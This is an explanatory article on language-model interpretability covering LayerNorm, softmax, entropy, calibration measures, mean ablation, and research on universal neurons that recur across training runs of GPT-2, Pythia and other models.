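# Universal neurons, entropy neurons and the regulation of confidence in language models

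## How a language model turns its internal state into a confident or hesitant prediction

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sometimes nearly all of the probability falls on one token, and sometimes it spreads over hundreds. Much of that difference comes from the text, since few words can follow "The capital of France is" and many can follow "She opened the". But the network also contains some neurons (individual units) whose main effect is to sharpen or flatten the prediction while mostly leaving the top token in place. Some of these reappear when researchers retrain the same model from a different random start, and neurons that recur in this way are called universal neurons. Most of the evidence on both points comes from open models with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers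 that training adjusts), so the findings may not hold for the leading commercial systems, which are much larger.

### From the residual stream to a probability

These models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. The vector at each token position, called the residual stream, starts as the token's embedding (its initial vector), and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text. Feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of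 this research, and can have tens of thousands in a large model.

The neurons sit inside the MLP layers. For an input $x$, the residual stream vector after a normalising step, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies its row by $x$, adds a constant and applies the function $\sigma$, which in the GPT-2 models leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation $n_i$. The neuron then adds $n_i\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The input weights and the constant therefore determine when the neuron fires, and the output weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. *Universal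 Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in both ways, and a neuron that is hard to interpret from one description can be easy to interpret from the other.

After the last MLP layer the residual stream goes through one more normalisation, LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation (the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero). It then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. For example, the vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0 and standard deviation about 2.24, so before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, the result is roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Doubling every entry first would give the same result, because the standard deviation would double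 too.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a variant called RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, where they hypothesized that LayerNorm works because of the rescaling and not the centring. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. The two agree exactly when the mean is zero, as in the example above. Adding 1 to every entry leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged but changes RMSNorm's to about (1.63, 0.82, 0, −0.82). In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent.

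The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary: 50,257 of them in GPT-2. A token's logit is high when the vector points along that token's row of the matrix. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities untouched. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps the tokens in the same order but changes how far apart they stand. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and had to continue "The cat sat on the":

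| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit divided by 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 | 0.950 | 2 | 0.665 |
| sofa | 3 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.245 |
| roof | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.090 |

"Mat" is the most likely prediction both times, but by a much smaller margin the second time. The final LayerNorm can produce this change because it divides by the residual stream's standard deviation, which scales every logit by the same factor, apart from the fixed contribution of $\beta$. Raising that standard deviation without otherwise affecting the logits therefore flattens the distribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this mechanism in the final-layer units known as entropy neurons.

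### Entropy and calibration

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The confident distribution in the table has an entropy of 0.048 + 0.144 + 0.014, or about 0.21 nats, and the hesitant one has 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217, or about 0.83 nats. With three tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to log 3, or about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, about 1.2 for the confident distribution and 2.3 for the hesitant one.

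Entropy depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on which answer is correct, so a model can have very low entropy and be wrong every time. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, among all predictions with confidence $p$, the share of correct ones should equal $p$, for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

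No finite set of predictions can check that condition at every value of $p$, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by how many predictions fall in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an ECE of 0.20. It is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose instead that it assigns 90% to only 60 of the answers, getting 42 right (still 70%), and 60% to the other 40, getting 24 right. Confidence matches accuracy in the second group, so the ECE falls to 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

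A well-known weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when the stated probabilities don't help a user decide which answers to doubt. The same model, which got 66 answers right in total, could bring its ECE to zero by attaching 66% to every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make this objection and add that ECE changes with the choice of bins. They point to the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and cannot be gamed in this way.

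Guo and colleagues also found that a simple correction often works best on image and text classifiers. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. The right-hand columns of the table show a temperature of 3. The temperature is the same for every input, but the standard deviation in LayerNorm changes from token to token, so a network that controlled this standard deviation could in principle lower its confidence only where it tends to be wrong.

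It is not obvious that a language model needs dedicated parts to regulate its confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note strong evidence that base models, those trained only to predict text, tend to have calibrated next-token probabilities. They attribute this to the training loss, which penalises low probability on the token that actually came next. If a model were 70% confident on some recognisable class of cases but right on only 60% of them, lowering its probabilities there would reduce the loss, so training should make that correction. The argument gives a reason to expect calibration in base models, but it does not show where in the network the correction happens, and a few specialised neurons are only one of many possibilities.

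### Confidence in a token, in an answer and in words

So far "confidence" has meant the probability of a single next token. People who call a chatbot overconfident usually mean something else, and the two meanings differ enough that any argument from neurons to behaviour can go wrong by confusing them.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore tend to score low, so researchers often use a per-token average (the geometric mean) instead. The same answer can also be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may produce "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either string alone understates the model's confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question and use a second model to group them by meaning. They take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's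 confidence in that meaning. By this measure, base models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on question answering (their confidence matched their accuracy) when they replied in a word or a sentence. They were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning (the later training that makes a model follow requests), or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

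Models also express confidence in their text, which is all that users see, as when a model writes "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat such statements, along with hedges and refusals, as separate from the token probabilities, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a possible internal reason for the mismatch. It finds that the direction in a model's activations that tracks whether its answer is accurate is almost at right angles to the direction that tracks its stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). Flattening the next-token distribution also doesn't necessarily lower the stated confidence. When a model is about to write a percentage, a flatter distribution makes the percentage more variable, which could move it either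 way.

A model's token confidence in an answer depends on the text that precedes it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given on four question sets and measured the probabilities the models assigned to those same answers after different prompts. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the models looked underconfident in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 combinations, the change of prompt also reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

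There is little public evidence of any kind for the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Mean ablation

To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. The commonest way of doing so in this literature is mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a large sample of text. In the notation of Stolfo and colleagues, for a final-layer neuron $i$ with average activation $\bar n_i$, the last residual stream vector becomes

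$$x^{-i}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}.$$

If a neuron's activation averages 0.5 but is 3 on the current token, the procedure subtracts 2.5 times the neuron's output vector. Researchers then rerun the remaining steps and compare the new loss, entropy or top token with the original.

The alternative, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation of an attention head removes both the head's average and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The same applies to neurons. Mean ablation would therefore have no effect on a neuron that fired at the same strength on every token, even if the model depended heavily on that constant activation.

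Mean ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can hurt performance. The replacement deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also give later steps a misleading value, or one inconsistent with the rest of the network, which they call spoofing. To isolate the first effect, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant caused only 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the apparent importance under mean ablation therefore came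 from spoofing. However, these were whole heads and blocks, and replacing a single neuron disturbs the network much less.

The opposite error is to underestimate a component because the rest of the network seems to compensate when it is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the network repairs nothing. On a true-or-false task in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they weakened in steps the one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict, and measured how later parts responded. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those had opposed the verdict neurons. This opposition was already present in the intact model and shrank as the signal weakened.

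This last problem mostly doesn't affect neurons in the final layer, since only LayerNorm and the unembedding come after them. Mean-ablating one of these neurons therefore gives a fairly clean measure, but only of how much its variation from token to token changes the next-token distribution.

### The universality hypothesis

Even GPT-2 Small has more than 36,000 neurons, too many to study by hand. One way to choose among them starts by asking whether two networks that begin from different random numbers and learn the same task end up with the same parts.

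In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers with the same design and training data. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in another whose activations correlated most closely with its own over the same images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. A core set of features appeared in every network, while other features appeared in one network and had no single counterpart in the others. Groups of units in different networks also tended to cover the same low-dimensional subspaces, but the individual units divided those subspaces differently.

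Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Zoom In*, claiming that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was mainly that they had seen a few simple image features, such as curve detectors, in several different networks. They also raised an objection that applies to any test by correlation, which is that different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, can fire on many of the same pictures.

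Olah and colleagues suggest that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

The hypothesis also suggests starting with the neurons that appear in every training run. Separate runs share their data, design and objective, but start from different random weights. A neuron that appears in all of them is therefore less likely to be an accident of the starting weights, and more likely to reflect something in the data or the task that training reliably picks up. This does not prove that the model relies on the neuron.

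Another reason Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across training runs is that they guessed these neurons were more likely to have a single meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such neurons are hard to reason about, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections. Gurnee and colleagues compared language models that differed only in their random seed and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons recurred. They took a different seed to be the smallest change one can make, so they treated this share as a rough upper bound for models that differ more.

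## Finding neurons that recur across training runs

The figure of 1 to 5 percent depends on what counts as the same neuron in two networks. Neuron 500 in layer 3 of one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in layer 3 of another, because the random starting weights affect which neuron ends up with which function. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the same text through every model and looked for pairs of neurons that fire on the same tokens.

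### Matching neurons by their activations

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" used replicas of GPT-2 that a Stanford group had trained from scratch with five random seeds at each of two sizes. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 (24 layers of 4,096). At each size, the paper compared a reference model, labelled *a*, with the other four. The models processed 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

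For a neuron $i$ in model $a$ and a neuron $j$ in another model $m$, they computed the Pearson correlation

$$\rho^{a,m}_{i,j}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $v^i$ is the list of the neuron's activations over all the tokens, $\mu_i$ their mean and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The measure ignores scale, so a neuron that fires half as strongly on the same tokens is still a perfect match.

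The researchers allowed matches between neurons in any two layers, which gives about 9.7 billion neuron pairs when comparing two GPT-2 Medium models. Two such models produce about 20 trillion activations on 100 million tokens. Instead of storing these activations, the researchers kept running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products of the two neurons' activations in each pair. From these totals, they could calculate every correlation at the end.

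Each neuron in model *a* then has a best match in each of the other four models. The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate to some degree with almost any neuron, so a high correlation must be compared with a baseline. Two layers can also hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues found in image classifiers. A neuron would then correlate moderately with several neurons in the other model without having a counterpart there.

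Gurnee and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by multiplying the activations of each layer in the other model by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation. Each unit of the rotated layer is a random mixture of all the neurons in the original layer. The layer as a whole still carries the same information, but its units no longer correspond to individual neurons. If real neurons match better than these mixtures do, the two models share individual neurons as well as the information in the layer.

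Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, one that fires on commas and one that fires on digits. A comma neuron in model *a* has a correlation of 1 with this layer's comma neuron. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees turns its two neurons into two mixtures of them, and model *a*'s comma neuron has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with each mixture. If training had produced the mixtures instead, the best real match would also have been 0.71, and the comparison with a rotated layer would have shown no advantage for real neurons.

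Write $r_{i,m}$ for the highest correlation that neuron $i$ reaches with any neuron in model $m$, and $r^{\text{rot}}_{i,m}$ for the highest it reaches with any unit of that model's rotated layers. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the four comparison models:

$$\text{excess}_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\bigl(r_{i,m}-r^{\text{rot}}_{i,m}\bigr).$$ Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models are 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76, and its best matches after rotation average 0.24. Its excess correlation is 0.79 − 0.24 = 0.55, and it counts as universal because it exceeds 0.5.

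The formula takes an average, so a neuron could pass with excellent matches in three models and none in the fourth. This seems to be uncommon. Among the GPT-2 Medium neurons above 0.5, the difference between a neuron's best match in the model where it was strongest and in the model where it was weakest was only 0.105 on average.

### How many neurons recur

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, which is 1.27 percent, although Gurnee and colleagues give the figure as 1.23. They found 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, one of a family of open models built for research, and 4.16 percent, or roughly 1,530 neurons, in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small therefore had more universal neurons than GPT-2 Medium, despite having fewer neurons overall.

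A neuron's best match in the other model also tended to lie at a similar depth, although the search covered every layer. Chance matches would not produce this pattern, and it suggests that certain kinds of computation happen at certain stages of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues called the high figure for GPT-2 Small surprising. They suggested that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but said that only experiments on larger models could settle the matter. Their own third model makes this explanation insufficient:

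| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Dropout in training | 10% | 10% | none |
| Position encoding | absolute | absolute | rotary |
| Share above 0.5 | 4.16% | 1.23% | 1.26% |

Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons and layers as GPT-2 Small, but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large. Something in the training recipe must therefore affect the share about as much as the step from Small to Medium does. The table lists some candidates, but three models are too few to choose among them.

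The gap between the two GPT-2 sizes might also come from the measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that excess correlation is a neuron's best match among real neurons minus its best match among rotated units. If the second grows faster with model size than the first, fewer neurons will pass in the larger model even if the real matches are just as good. They propose recounting with one fixed baseline for all model sizes. They did not recompute the GPT-2 result, so this explanation is a conjecture, and it would not explain Pythia-160M either.

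### What the recurring neurons respond to

Universal neurons typically have larger weights than other neurons in their layer. Training penalises the squared size of all weights (a technique called weight decay), so large weights have to reduce the loss enough to outweigh the penalty, and Gurnee and colleagues take them as a sign of importance. This inference is loose, because they found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium are uninteresting units that fire on the marker at the start of a text.

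Universal neurons also fire rarely. The constant added to their input is strongly negative, so the sum that enters the activation function usually stays below zero and only occasionally becomes very large. The distribution of these sums has high skew (one long tail) and high kurtosis (many extreme values), while most other neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution. A neuron that detects one specific thing should show this pattern of rare, large inputs, but so should a neuron with two rare and unrelated triggers, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of a single meaning.

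To find out what the neurons detect, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation $v$ that the label $y$ accounts for,

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

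where $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label. Imagine a neuron whose activation averages 5 on the 1 percent of tokens that contain a digit and 0 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.1 within each group. Its total variance is about 0.35, so the label scores about 0.71.

Neurons in the most common family each fire on a single word or word piece, and most are in the first two layers. Their existence is surprising because the token's embedding already identifies the token. They probably exist because a common word such as "on" has up to four tokens, with and without a capital and with and without a leading space. Some neurons respond differently to these variants, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses these neurons to add information that doesn't fit in the embedding. A subfamily responds to letters of the alphabet. Each alphabet neuron fires most strongly on the token for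 its own letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. In GPT-2 Medium, 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind.

Other neurons do not depend on the current token. Previous-token neurons, found most often in layers 4 to 6, depend on the token before it, and one fires almost exactly when that token contains a comma. Position neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2, depend on the token's position in the passage. They too repeat information the model already has, because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position at the start.

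Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms and occur at every depth. Topic neurons respond to a subject or setting. One fires on places in Canada, another on places in Japan, and others on medical writing or any text not in English. Topics are hard to label automatically, so the tests probably missed many of these neurons. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons promote or suppress a particular set of tokens, an effect that is easy to read from their output weights.

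These families are good evidence that many recurring neurons are interpretable, but not that they are more interpretable than other neurons, because the search for families began with neurons that had already passed the cutoff. Some of the other 97,000 neurons in GPT-2 Medium might fit a family just as well.

### Near-duplicates

Many universal neurons also have near-copies within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that fire on the start-of-text marker, and several different neurons can respond to the same word. This redundancy looks wasteful, since one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect as two. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible reasons for it.

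Weight decay might favour duplicate neurons. Two duplicates with an output weight of 1 each write as much as one neuron with a weight of 2, but the penalty on squared weights is 2 instead of 4. But each duplicate also needs its own input weights, and the penalty on those partly or fully offsets the reduction. Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, might also favour duplicates, but in these models it acts on the output of the whole MLP layer and not on single neurons, so a duplicate gives little protection. The duplicates might also be left over from early in training, when they were useful.

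In the remaining two explanations, the neurons are not exact copies. They may all respond to the same common trigger while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. Or they may detect the same thing with independent errors, so that their sum is more reliable than any single neuron (the average of four such detectors has half the typical error of one). The researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few true duplicates, which favours these two explanations over the others.

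If averaging the copies cancels out their errors, each copy may still have a single meaning. If the copies share only their most common trigger, then universal neurons are partly polysemantic, and a high correlation between two models shows only that their neurons share that trigger. To tell the two explanations apart, one could check whether the tokens on which two copies' activations differ form recognisable groups or look like noise.

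### When recurring neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. It used the same cutoff as the earlier study and the same kind of rotated baseline, on 5 million tokens, but scored each pair of models separately, so a neuron could be universal with respect to one model and not another. On average, 4.74 percent of neurons passed after 100,000 training steps, 5.56 percent after 200,000 and 5.71 percent after 300,000. The separate scoring may explain why these figures are higher than the earlier study's 4.16 percent, since it is easier for a neuron to have a good match in one other model than a good average across four.

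The first of these measurements comes a quarter of the way through training, when the share had already reached 83 percent of its later value. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the earlier period in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They use a different rule, under which two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The rule involves no minimum correlation and no rotation, so it accepts weaker matches. They applied it to two Pythia models trained from different seeds at each of five sizes. The table gives the number of matches for four of the sizes, and the last column gives the final number as a share of all neurons.

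| Model | Neurons | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 25,000 | Step 143,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Before training, almost no neurons match across runs, and by step 25,000 the number of matches has nearly stabilized. In the two larger models, the number first rises above its final level. At step 1,000, the 410M models have almost twice as many matched neurons as at the end of training.

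The predictions of separately trained models follow a similar course. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token probabilities of such models differ during training. The models quickly become alike, then quickly diverge, and finally converge again slowly if they are large enough. Frequent tokens and function words such as "the" converge faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. Perhaps all models first learn the same simple statistics of frequent words, with similar neurons, and then diverge on harder material. Nobody has tested whether the two patterns have this common cause.

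Universal neurons usually stay universal. More than 80 percent of those that Nandan and colleagues found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. If universality at one checkpoint were unrelated to universality at the next, the figure would be between 5 and 6 percent. Persistence exceeded 90 percent in the last two layers and was lowest around layers 2 to 5. These numbers probably understate the stability, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as no longer universal.

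### What happens when researchers remove them

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the loss and the next-token probabilities changed. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, but they report minimal change from removing all the non-universal ones.

Taken literally, the second result is very surprising. The non-universal neurons are about 94 percent of the total, and their weights make up more than half of the parameters in GPT-2 Small's layers. If the model predicts almost as well without them, nearly all of its MLP computation has little effect on its predictions. Zero ablation should also have increased the damage, because it removes a neuron's average output, which tends to be larger for neurons that fire often.

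A more ordinary reading is that the researchers removed a sample of non-universal neurons as large as the universal group. They call the second group "control (non-universal) neurons" when describing the method, which would fit a sample. Their results, however, refer to all non-universal neurons, and they never give the number removed or mention matching the groups in size. If the groups were the same size, the experiment shows that universal neurons matter more per neuron than others. If they were not, the result needs checking before anyone builds on it.

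Nandan and colleagues repeated the removal one layer at a time, and removing universal neurons from the first layer did by far the most damage. The single-token neurons are found there, and their output feeds into every later layer. A fair comparison therefore needs control neurons from the same layers as the universal neurons.

Dravid and colleagues made such a comparison, again with zero ablation. In Pythia-160M they removed the 2,672 neurons that had a match in GPT-2, about 7 percent of the total. As a control, they removed the same number of unmatched neurons, distributed the same way over layers, in five random draws. Removing the matched neurons did disproportionate damage to the model's predictions. Group size and depth do not explain the difference in this one small model, but the experiment does not show why the matched neurons matter more. If they have larger weights, as the universal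 neurons in GPT-2 do, removing them takes more out of the residual stream than removing the controls, whether or not they recur in other models. Controls with equally large weights would separate the effect of weight size from that of recurrence.

### What the 0.5 cutoff can support

Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists for calling a neuron universal, and the count depends heavily on the one chosen. At 300,000 steps, Nandan and colleagues found 11.33 percent of neurons above 0.4, 5.71 percent above 0.5 and 2.41 percent above 0.6, so each increase of 0.1 cuts the share by about half or more. No clear gap separates universal neurons from the rest. The share was higher at later checkpoints for all three thresholds, so the growth during training is a firmer finding than any single percentage.

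An idealised model by Dravid and colleagues gives a sense of what a given correlation means. Suppose two matched neurons respond to one common feature and also pick up unrelated signals that differ between the models. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the ratio of the feature's variance to all other variance in each neuron. Their correlation is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}.$$

When the two ratios are equal, this is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the common feature. If a neuron's rotated baseline is 0.2, it passes the cutoff with an average best correlation just above 0.7, and as much as 30 percent of its variance could still come from something the other models do not share. A universal neuron can therefore have a second meaning specific to its own model.

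Failing the test is just as ambiguous. It means that no single neuron in the other model closely matches the one tested, but that model may represent the same thing with a combination of several neurons. Researchers disagree about whether such combinations are better units of analysis than individual neurons.

### Other families and larger models

All these comparisons of seeds hold the design and training data fixed, so a neuron might recur because the copies share a particular tokenizer, dataset or set of layer sizes. Gurnee and colleagues expected larger changes to leave fewer universal neurons. The results of Dravid and colleagues, who used a more lenient matching rule, allow a rough check. Pythia-160M had 3,156 matches with a second Pythia trained from another seed. It had 2,672 matches, only about 15 percent fewer, with GPT-2, which has a different tokenizer, training text and position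 encoding.

Dravid and colleagues extended the comparison between families to Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Because the tokenizers differ, they aligned activations by the text each token covers. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60 percent. The number of matches stayed very low and did not grow this way in untrained networks, or when the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that the texts no longer corresponded.

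This supports the guess that the share of recurring neurons falls as models grow, but it does not replicate the original test. With the rotated baseline and the 0.5 cutoff, the number of recurring neurons fell from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, while the number of mutual best matches rises with size. Neither control rotates the activations, so they rule out chance matches, but many of the matched neurons could still be only loosely alike. Both studies compare seeds only in models of up to about 0.4 billion parameters, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the rotated test on larger models.

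Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling share to competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. A network with $N$ neurons has a budget proportional to $N$ for keeping features pure, meaning separate from others in their own neurons. Purity has diminishing returns, since separating a heavily mixed feature helps more than perfecting a nearly pure one. The best use of the budget gives the most important features the purest neurons and leaves all features beyond a certain rank mixed together. That rank grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the network. Pure neurons are the ones that recur, because each network mixes the remaining features in its own way.

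An exponent below 1 is weak support for this theory, since a suitable $\beta$ can reproduce any such value. The theory also predicts that the recurring neurons should become purer as models grow, which is a stronger test. Dravid and colleagues found that in Pythia the kurtosis of matched neurons' inputs rises with model size, while it stays nearly flat for the other neurons.

The researchers also used the activation of one matched neuron, in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also fires on JavaScript scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. Because the researchers chose both neurons for the demonstration, the result shows that a recurring neuron can be this specific but doesn't establish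 how specific such neurons usually are.

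## Neurons that promote or suppress tokens, or switch attention heads off

Comparing activations across models shows when a neuron fires, but not how it affects the prediction. Determining the effect requires looking at the neuron's output weights. These are easiest to interpret in the late layers, where little computation remains between the neuron and the logits.

### Reading a role from the output weights

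If no later layer reacts to the vector $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ that a neuron with activation $n$ adds to the residual stream, the unembedding matrix turns it into a change in every token's logit, proportional to

$$e=W_U\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

The vector $e$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. When the neuron fires, it raises the logits of tokens with positive entries and lowers those of tokens with negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues first fold the learned scales of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weight matrices. They also centre $W_U$ so that the entries of $e$ average zero, which does not affect the probabilities.

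The calculation leaves out the division in the final LayerNorm and, for a neuron below the last layer, everything that later layers do with its output. The second omission can be serious. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the one the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models. It found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In the models that show the pattern, it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. The output weights of a neuron in the middle of a Llama model are therefore a less reliable guide to its effect on the output than those of a neuron near the end, or of one in GPT-2.

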